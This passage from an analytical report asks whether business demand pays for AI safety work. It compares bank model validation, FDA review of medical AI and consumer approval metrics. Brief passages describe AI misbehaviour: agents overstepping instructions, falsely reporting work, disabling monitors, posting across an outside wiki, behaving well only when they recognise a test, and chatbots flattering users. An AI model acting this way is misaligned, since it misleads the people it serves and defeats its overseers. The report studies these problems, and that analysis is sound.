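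Microsoft had already put similar ideas into a draft code of conduct for its MAI models in September. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes more specific clauses. Models must not hide information from human auditors. When they work on their own, they need an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new permission. Text that an agent finds in a file or on a website has no authority over it by default, a rule meant to stop strangers from directing the agent through planted instructions. If a model can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

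That last clause gives up some capability for safety. Accepting that trade would show that a customer's demand for safety is more than talk, but no customer has done so yet. Microsoft does not use the draft in training, and a revised version will not guide model development until 2027. The draft also doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis, whose consultancy sells compliance services, advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of the vendor's position and not as a control. A company could, for example, test whether an agent stops at the agreed point.

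Nadella's essay is also a seller's view of what buyers need. Microsoft sells the identity, security and management software his plan calls for, and it hosts models from several developers, so it would gain if companies used many models and bought the controls separately. Still, he runs a company with very many business customers and should know what they ask for. OpenAI's monitoring is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI has spent money to build it and offers it to customers. Neither shows how much more a business would pay for an agent it can stop.

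### Does this demand pay for alignment research?

One hopeful argument is that businesses will fund alignment research because they are harmed when agents misbehave. A wholesaler, for example, loses money if an agent exceeds its instructions, so it will prefer a developer whose agents stay within them. The opposing view is that businesses will pay to contain and document failures but not to fix their causes.

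Nadella's essay supports the second view. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and concludes that the most trustworthy system is one that "enables us to trust the model the least". A buyer who follows his advice has less reason to pay for a trustworthy model. Suppose an agent fails in one of every 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $5,000, an average of $5 per task. Research that halves the number of failures is then worth $2.50 per task to the buyer. If approvals and monitoring already stop 90% of failures before they do harm, the average loss is $0.50 per task and the same research is worth only $0.25.

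The hopeful argument is still partly right, because stopping an agent costs money. If every stopped task also wastes $500 of staff time, the research is worth almost $0.48 per task. The calculation also assumes that containment works equally well against every failure. It would work much worse against an agent that disables its monitor, so buyers would have good reason to pay for models that don't do this. Microsoft's draft code supports the same conclusion. Whether a model hides its traces from auditors or resists shutdown depends on its training, and it takes alignment work to make sure that it does neither, even when it could get away with it.

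Developers seem to be spending more on alignment and monitoring. The blog thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company has shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He did not attribute this to customers, and embarrassment over public incidents or the company's own concern could explain it equally well.

On this evidence, businesses probably pay for some alignment work, mainly on misbehaviour they run into often, such as agents that overstep instructions or report work they haven't done. They pay for containment more directly. Neither kind of spending gives a developer much reason to check whether a model that behaves well in every situation a customer is likely to see would behave badly in a rare one. Containment and alignment may even conflict, because a developer who trains a model until its monitor stops raising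 alarms may have taught it what the monitor misses instead of how to behave.

### Outside the contract

Customers buy records of what agents do for them, but the October incidents took place inside OpenAI, where no customer's log or approval step applied. The public knows about them because OpenAI published them under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme it launched in September 2026 with six reports.

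OpenAI launched the scheme after a case that also affected people who weren't its customers. Its agents had posted to outside websites, and the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed this publicly. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The wiki's owners had no contract that entitled them to a log, a warning or compensation.

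Businesses also have little reason to share what they find in their logs. If the wholesaler finds that its agent lied, a warning would help thousands of other companies, but publishing it would bring the wholesaler some embarrassment and no benefit. Nadella wants companies to disclose such failures across the industry. A pattern too rare for any one customer to notice might be obvious to a developer that could see all its customers' logs, but zero data retention makes that harder.

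Ordinary contracts do the least to address the largest harms. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models that could escape human control or help someone carry out cyberattacks or build biological or nuclear weapons. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024 with government support. The wholesaler would bear only a tiny share of the harm from such a disaster, and a customer who wanted help with a weapon would prefer a model whose use was not logged.

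## How banks validate models

Companies can use logs to work out what went wrong after an AI system makes a mistake, but banks also want evidence before they rely on a model. They have collected it for decades through validation, independent testing of whether a model is fit for a defined use. Validation is a form of assurance, meaning evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, checked by someone other than the builder.

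From 2011 until April 2026, American banks followed the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies then replaced it with looser guidance that leaves out generative AI. The old steps are still useful because they show what a careful buyer would want to know about a model, and how little of it a bank can find out about a language model.

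### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

A bank first had to decide which of its tools were models. Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include an expert's judgement. This definition covered a formula that predicted loan losses but not a written lending policy.

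The bank then listed its models in an inventory, including those still in development or recently retired. Each entry gave the model's purpose, any limits on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validations. The purpose mattered because even a correct model can do damage if someone uses it for a job it does not suit.

Validation had three parts. Validators assessed the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and data. In outcomes analysis, they compared its predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring lasted as long as the bank used the model and included a review at least once a year. All three applied to vendors' models as well as the bank's own.

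The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if nobody has to respond to their reports.

### Validating a credit score

Suppose a bank's analysts build a model that estimates the chance that a customer will default on a $10,000 personal loan within a year. The bank records in its model inventory that the model is for customers who apply at a branch.

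A validator who did not help build the model first reviews its design. She reads the documentation and checks whether each variable has a sensible link to repayment and whether the data resemble current applicants. She also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how the output responds. If a 1% rise in income moved a customer's predicted risk from 4% to 9%, the model would be unstable.

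For the outcomes analysis, she takes 10,000 recent loans that the analysts did not use and groups them by predicted risk. The figures are invented.

| Predicted risk of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Expected range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 36–64 | 54 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 99–141 | 131 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 174–226 | 290 |

If the predictions are right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults in a group will fall within its range about 95% of the time. The model passes in the first two groups and fails badly in the third. It still ranks customers correctly, since the groups with higher predicted risk defaulted more often. A test of ranking alone would have missed the fault, which is one reason the regulators wanted banks to use several tests.

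The ranges would be too narrow if many borrowers defaulted together, as they do in a recession, so the validator checks whether the extra defaults came in one bad month. They did not, and most came from customers who had applied through the bank's new website. The model was sound for its original purpose, but the bank had started using it for a different group of people without testing it on them.

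At a loss of $6,000 per default, the 90 unexpected defaults cost the bank $540,000. But the head of lending may not welcome this finding, because the riskiest customers also pay the most interest. Effective challenge therefore depends on the validator's influence. SR 11-7 called for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model, so the bank could stop automatic approvals in the third group until the analysts had corrected the estimates.

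The bank then monitors the model for new faults. One useful sign is how often loan officers override it. If they keep approving people the model would reject, and those people repay, the model probably needs revision. The bank can also compare the model's scores with a credit bureau's, although agreement might only mean that both contain the same error.

The lending team could do some of this work itself, but the regulators gave good reasons not to rely on the team. People who use a model rarely object to results that benefit them, so a team that earns a bonus for each new loan is unlikely to complain that the model approves too many.

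### The same steps with a language model

Now suppose the bank buys access to a general-purpose language model. Staff use it to summarise loan applications, draft letters to customers and look up lending rules.

The first difficulty is that it may not count as a model. SR 11-7 defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a summary is not one, so most of these uses would have fallen outside the definition. The regulators added that banks should have rigorous controls on more qualitative tools, but did not explain what those controls would involve.

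The model is also hard to enter in the inventory, because it has no single intended use. The bank could make a separate entry for each use, much as SR 11-7 called for separate entries when variations of a model needed separate validation. But staff will find new uses faster than validators can test them. A clerk who has used the model to summarise applications may ask it which applicant looks more reliable, and it will answer even if no one has validated it for that use.

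To assess conceptual soundness, the validator needs to know how the developer built the model and with which data. Under SR 11-7, banks were to require this kind of evidence from vendors and check whether the data represented their own situation. Developers of leading language models disclose little about their training data, and even full disclosure would not let the validator trace a particular answer to its source. The validator can still test how the model responds to small changes in its input, for example by rewording the same application in ten ways and comparing the summaries. This may show that the model is unstable, but not why.

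Outcomes analysis also fails, because a summary has no single correct version to compare it with, whereas a loan is either repaid or not. The validator can ask experienced loan officers to grade a sample, though they may disagree about which omissions matter. The sample also has to be large. If the officers find no serious errors in 500 summaries, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 a year at a bank that produces 100,000 summaries annually. If the test uses public documents, the validator can't rule out that the developer trained the model on them, which would inflate the result.

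Ongoing monitoring depends on the bank knowing when its model changes. SR 11-7 called for banks to validate material changes and to have controls so that only approved people could alter the code. But a vendor can update a language model overnight without changing its name. Some developers sell fixed versions, which solves the problem until they retire the version the bank has tested. The bank then has to repeat its tests on a new model by the developer's deadline.

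Even effective challenge becomes weaker with a language model. The validator of the credit score could get the analysts to correct it. She can restrict how the bank uses a language model, but a single bank has little power to make the developer retrain it.

The steps work much better if the bank validates one narrow use. Suppose the model only reads payslips and enters the customer's monthly income. Each payslip has one right answer, so the validator can compare 2,000 entries with figures clerks have checked. She doesn't need the training data to measure the error rate, and she can rerun the test whenever the version changes. A bank that works this way has reason to pay a developer for fixed versions and advance notice of updates, but much less reason to pay for good behaviour in situations that never arise when the model reads payslips.

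### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The table compares the 2011 text with the 2026 version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
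| Model | Any quantitative method that fits the definition | Only "complex" ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
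| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks that don't follow it | Expected to bring their policies into line | No criticism from supervisors for this alone |

The regulators say they excluded generative and agentic AI, including language models, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as credit scoring models. The regulators still expect each bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems. They can also act against a bank whose poor handling of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

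In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own set of AI questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank may therefore face detailed questions about an AI system that no federal guidance covers.

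The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary chatbots. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would have worse consequences, where the bank gives the system more agency, and where people supervise it less closely. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes fixed-rule software like the payments agent.

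Testing and vendor risk both come under what the OCC calls assurance, or evidence that controls continue to work. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. Banks may also adapt their validation to systems whose answers vary or that a vendor continuously updates. These are two of the problems that the validator of the language model could not solve, and permission to adapt the tests does not show banks how to solve them. A more concrete suggestion is that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

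The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Banks will probably still read it closely to learn what an examiner may ask.

In September 2026, the agencies also proposed replacing their separate 2023 guidance on vendors and other third parties with a less detailed version. Banks would remain liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities on their behalf, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). This liability gives a bank a financial reason to check a vendor's model even though the guidance, like SR 26-2, would not be binding. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party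 risk management guidance* (2026) announced a one-month extension of the public comment period, to 16 December.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the UK's banks, published its own principles for model risk in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, and they took effect in May 2024. Much of the content resembles SR 11-7, including the inventory and independent validation. But the British definition of a model also covers qualitative outputs, so it can include a language model that writes summaries. Banks are supposed to assess themselves against the principles every year, plan how to fix any shortfalls, and make a named senior manager responsible. The principles apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out many smaller banks. The banks they cover have a stronger reason than American banks to try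 to validate language models, but the technical obstacles are the same, and the principles can't give validators access to training data that developers keep secret.

### Would banks validate models without supervisors?

Banks have an obvious reason to validate a model that could lose them money. In the credit-score example, validation found a fault that cost $540,000. Validation that took $200,000 of staff time would pay for itself within a year if it had at least a 37% chance of finding such a fault. In 2011, the regulators described many of the activities in SR 11-7 as common industry practice.

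That is weaker evidence of private demand than it seems, because supervisors had already shaped industry practice. The OCC had published guidance on validation in 2000, and bank capital rules explicitly required validation at some banks. The regulators also saw reasons why banks would validate too little if left alone. They warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when a bank has few losses and its validators have the weakest case for a larger budget.

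Under SR 26-2, supervisors will not criticise banks just for departing from the guidance. If large banks keep their validation teams anyway, they probably value the work. But they may also keep the teams because they expect the rules to tighten again, and rebuilding a team would cost more than keeping one for a few years. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

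Fear of lawsuits may create some demand for safety in generative AI, even without pressure from supervisors. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. There were presumably very few cases in 2021, so the percentage exaggerates the change. Still, banks have more reason to reduce risks they can't insure.

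A small bank with a tenth as many loans would lose only $54,000 a year from the same fault in its credit score, so a $200,000 validation would not be worth buying even if it were certain to find the fault. But if 100 banks shared the cost of having a laboratory test a vendor's model once, each would pay $2,000. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report on managing vendor risk, trade groups ask regulators to support standards and certification. This is some evidence that banks want assurance, although they would also like someone else to provide it. A shared certificate could show that a model reads payslips accurately, but not that it suits every bank's customers.

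The evidence suggests that without supervisory requirements, large banks would keep validating models whose errors quickly cost them money, but would be more likely to cut back on documentation, repeat reviews and tests of models whose errors work in their favour. Supervisors therefore seem to add most where banks have the least interest of their own in validation.

### Harm that validation misses

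The credit score can also harm people by leading the bank to reject them. Suppose it overestimates the risk of customers who have recently moved to the country. The bank rejects many who would have repaid, and without loans, they don't appear in the repayment data. The validator's comparison of predicted and actual defaults could still look perfect. The bank loses a little interest on each mistake, while the rejected customer may lose the chance to buy a car and take a better job.

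Laws against discrimination in lending cover part of this harm, and they apply regardless of the guidance on models. But SR 26-2 defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a bank that follows it closely could treat wrongly rejected customers as a minor cost. In April, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance with the law.

Validation also assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring model, which applies the same formula whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may be able to tell a test from real work. If an agent follows its payment limits only when it recognises a test, it will pass when a validator compares its actions with those limits, and more test cases of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

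Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to consider how several models could fail at once because they shared data or assumptions, but each bank looked only at its own models. If fifty banks detect fraud with the same vendor's language model, a thief who finds a way past it can use the same method against all of them. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that regulators are stepping up efforts to contain the risks of AI in banking. A bank can reduce its exposure by keeping a second system from another vendor, but it would pay the full cost, and much of the benefit of a more stable banking system would go to everyone else.

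## How medical AI is validated for an intended use

Validation of a medical device starts from the use its maker claims for it, whereas banks validate a model for the use they give it themselves. The device maker writes a statement of intended use, covering what the product is for, which patients it suits and who should operate it. A regulator then judges whether the product is safe and effective for that use.

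The intended use also determines whether the regulator examines the product. In US law, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from labels, advertisements and other evidence. A company can sell a wristband for counting steps without the FDA's permission, but it normally needs permission to sell the same wristband for detecting an irregular heartbeat.

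### Routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new product has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. This often requires no clinical trial. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device, so a product can be the latest in a long series of such comparisons with little clinical evidence behind it.

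A maker whose low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate can file a De Novo request. The FDA weighs the evidence for the device itself and, if it grants the request, sets special controls that later devices of the same type must also meet. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

All three routes were designed for products that change slowly, whereas software companies may want to release an update every month. A predetermined change control plan lets them release updates within limits that FDA has agreed in advance. UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has such a plan. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may add languages, newly approved insulins and new ways of entering data, among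 other changes. Each update must pass every test, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same readings and settings always produce the same dose. The company needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use, but not for updates that follow the plan.

Such a plan would help the bank whose vendor can change a language model overnight, but it covers only changes the maker can describe beforehand. UpDoc's list does not include replacing a language model with a newer one. The newer model's behaviour would be much harder to predict than the effects of a Spanish translation.

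### Validating a tool that reads eye photographs

IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. FDA granted the De Novo request for it in 2018. The intended use, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, is to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. The photographs must come from a Topcon NW400 camera. FDA's warnings rule out using the software to screen for other eye diseases or for diabetes itself.

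The maker enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's answers. The maker had discussed the pass marks with FDA in advance. The software had to detect the disease in at least 85% of patients who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those who didn't (its specificity).

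For the 819 patients with complete results, the software and the expert readers compared as follows.

| | Experts found disease | Experts found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software found disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software found no disease | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87.4% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5% of those without it. Both results passed, but the margin of error for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 93%, so the true figure could be slightly below the pass mark.

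In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report that IDx-DR missed almost 13% of cases in the clinic, while an almost identical system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, missing 3%. A buyer who saw only the laboratory score would have expected about a quarter as many missed cases. They attribute the gap partly to the novices' poorer photographs and partly to the more detailed images that the experts graded.

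The trial also shows why the choice of patients matters. About 73% of the people the software flagged had the disease. If a clinic used it on 1,000 people, only 5% of whom had the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would find about 44 of the 50 cases and raise 99 false alarms. Only 31% of the people it flagged would have the disease.

A result can also be correct for the intended use and still mislead the patient. Eleven of the 819 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not meant to detect this sign, but a patient who hears that the test found nothing may skip an eye examination if no one passes on FDA's warning about glaucoma.

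### How much evidence most devices have

FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Few had a trial like that of IDx-DR. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices. Nearly 47% did not describe a study design, and only six devices had reported data from randomised trials. Some makers may have given FDA evidence that the public summaries omit, but a hospital without access to that evidence can't use it to decide whether to buy a device.

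Lin and colleagues also found that makers had recalled 40 of the devices, or 5.8%. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices against recall records and found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that testing before sale could have caught some of the faults. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, but neither had most other AI devices, so this doesn't prove that trials prevent recalls. Recall rates are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a recall may involve only a software fix, and a tool whose missed tumours go unnoticed may never be recalled.

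A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of the authorised devices uses generative AI. But UpDoc had announced in June that its cleared app uses language models to talk to patients. FDA did not mention a language model in its public summary of the app, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the announcement might refer to a newer version. The official count is therefore zero, but it should be one if UpDoc's description applies to the product FDA cleared.

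Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that FDA has cleared chest X-ray software developed from a foundation model. The software locates abnormalities in an image. Harrison.ai's software, which drafts whole radiology reports, received FDA's breakthrough designation in November. This designation gives a maker closer contact with FDA during development but does not allow it to sell the product.

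### The same chatbot under four descriptions

Suppose a developer has a chatbot that can discuss any subject, including insulin. The table shows how its regulatory position in the US might depend on what the developer says it is for. The descriptions are invented.

| Developer's description | Likely position | Evidence FDA needs before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Answers questions on any subject" | Not a medical device | None |
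| "Helps you eat and sleep better" | General wellness product | None |
| "Suggests a treatment to doctors and explains why" | Decision support, probably exempt | None |
| "Tells patients with diabetes how much insulin to take" | Medical device | Depends on the route |

The model could be identical in all four cases and give a patient the same wrong insulin dose, but only the developer in the last row would have had to show FDA any evidence. A developer can therefore avoid validation by claiming less than its product can do.

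Unlike an encyclopedia, a general chatbot can take a patient's symptoms and reply with a personal recommendation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. There is still a reasonable case for exempting general chatbots from FDA review, since FDA does not review encyclopedias and no trial could cover every health question people might ask. A developer's wording doesn't fully protect a product from FDA oversight, because the product's functions can also bring it under that oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

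Device companies consider these rules when choosing what to build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. This suggests their makers expect clearance to cost more than customers would pay for it. Uncertainty about what FDA will require is probably another reason.

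UpDoc sought FDA clearance for a narrow intended use. A doctor sets the treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates each dose, and the language model only handles the conversation, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The company could therefore use an older insulin-dosing system as its predicate. The FDA marked clinical studies as "Not applicable", although UpDoc had to test whether patients and doctors could use the app safely.

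Using a fixed algorithm to calculate doses prevents the model from inventing one, but the algorithm can't correct false information. If a patient reports a blood sugar reading of 115 and the model records 215, the algorithm may work as designed and still produce a dangerous dose. Innolitics identifies the model's extraction of facts from conversation as the main risk in such a design. Validators can test this step by comparing thousands of recorded values with what patients said, much as a bank would test a model that reads payslips.

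### FDA's looser and still unfinished rules

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, software must advise health professionals, let them review the basis for its advice, and not analyse medical images. In January 2026, FDA went further and said it would not enforce device rules against certain software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. It also relaxed its oversight of wellness products that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, and withdrew guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA's commissioner presented the two new policies as a way to promote AI, although neither mentions AI specifically.

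FDA has not yet decided how to treat generative AI devices. In August, it published a discussion paper proposing to rate their risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA did not clarify which generative tools count as devices. FDA also did not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

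Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an approach similar to the training of doctors, who pass examinations and then work under supervision. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Patients would get useful tools sooner, but the first patients to use them would bear more of the risk. Monitoring would also have to detect harm quickly, which is difficult when a wrong answer leads to an illness months later.

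FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. Foundation model developers could voluntarily send FDA confidential information about a model, and device makers could cite it with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Banks struggle to get information about models from their vendors, and this arrangement could ease the same problem in medicine because FDA could examine what a vendor won't show its customers. However, a developer that earns little from medicine has little reason to send FDA this information.

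By November, FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two risk factors but wants FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

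The European Union also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but it exempts less decision-support software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is usually at least Class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. The maker then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices for a fee. So a chatbot that suggests treatments to doctors could need a certificate in Germany even though FDA doesn't regulate it. A general chatbot whose developer claims no medical purpose isn't subject to device rules in the EU or the United States.

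### What hospitals check for themselves

Hospitals want to know whether a tool works on their own patients and with their own equipment, which FDA clearance does not establish. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run such tests, so cost may be an obstacle, as it is for the small bank for which a $200,000 validation isn't worthwhile.

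These tests are better evidence of private demand than FDA filings, because device law does not require hospitals to run them. They matter more for software outside FDA's oversight, since the hospital may be the only organisation that checks it before use. What happens after purchase is less clear. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience this is "not always happening".

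### Who tests, against what, and who pays

The table compares the two systems in the US.

| | Banks | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Bank staff who did not build the model | The maker, with FDA reviewing the results |
| Against what | The bank's own use of the model, and later outcomes | The maker's intended use, and a predicate or pass marks |
| Who pays | The bank | The maker, which can pass on the cost in its price |
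| Power to reject | The bank can restrict the model | FDA can keep the device off the market |

A bank tests a model in the setting where it will be used, but has little influence over a large vendor. Although the FDA has that influence, it relies on evidence from a company that wants to sell the product. The IDx-DR trial limited the effect of this conflict of interest by using masked expert readers and setting the pass marks in advance. One test by the manufacturer can also serve every hospital that buys the device, so each hospital pays only a small part of the cost.

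Several of these practices could carry over to general-purpose AI. Developers could set pass marks before testing a model, include ordinary users as well as experts in the tests, and have outsiders grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. They could also tell customers in advance which updates they may make and which tests they will repeat. Businesses would have reason to pay for this if it saves them from testing a model themselves, such as one that reads payslips.

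Intended use is much harder to apply to general-purpose models, because each has thousands of uses and its developer can't run a trial for every one. Developers could validate the most common or dangerous uses separately and label the rest as untested, but people would still ask a chatbot about insulin even if that use were labeled untested. Validators have to test for some harms regardless of intended use. No developer sells a model for making biological weapons, so a validator who tested only whether a model was fit for its stated purpose would never check whether it could help someone make them.

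## Approval and engagement in consumer products

No regulator checks general chatbots before people ask them for advice on matters such as insulin or family quarrels, and developers rarely learn how the advice turned out. Developers rely instead on two kinds of evidence that are easy to collect. User approval is how people rate an answer at the time, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button or choosing between two drafts. Engagement is how often and how long they use the product. Both differ from user welfare, which is how well a person's life goes by standards they would endorse on reflection.

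Suppose a man shouts at his sister about their mother's care, then asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. It tells him his anger was justified. He gives the answer a thumbs-up and comes back every evening to talk about the family, so approval and engagement are both high. But he never apologises, and he and his sister eventually stop speaking. A chatbot that had helped him write an apology in five minutes might have got a mediocre rating and less use.

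The first chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For most requests, the three measures give the same result. Someone who gets a recipe that works will rate it well, use the chatbot again and eat a good dinner. The measures differ mainly when users can't judge an answer or would rather not hear a true one.

### How ratings reach the model

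Developers improve chatbots partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines many signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. Developers also train preference models, which predict what people would prefer and so can score answers that nobody has rated.

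The weight given to each signal matters a great deal. In this invented example, a main score rewards accuracy and good advice, and a second score predicts the share of users who would click thumbs-up.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted approval | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

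Once approval counts for more than 40%, training favours flattering answers, even though nobody at the company decided it should.

Developers also use user reactions to decide whether to release a model. In an A/B test, a small, randomly chosen group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Companies that sell apps also watch retention, the share of users who are still active after a week or a month. A week-long test can show that people come back more often, but it can't detect harm that appears months later, such as a falling-out with a family member.

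### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

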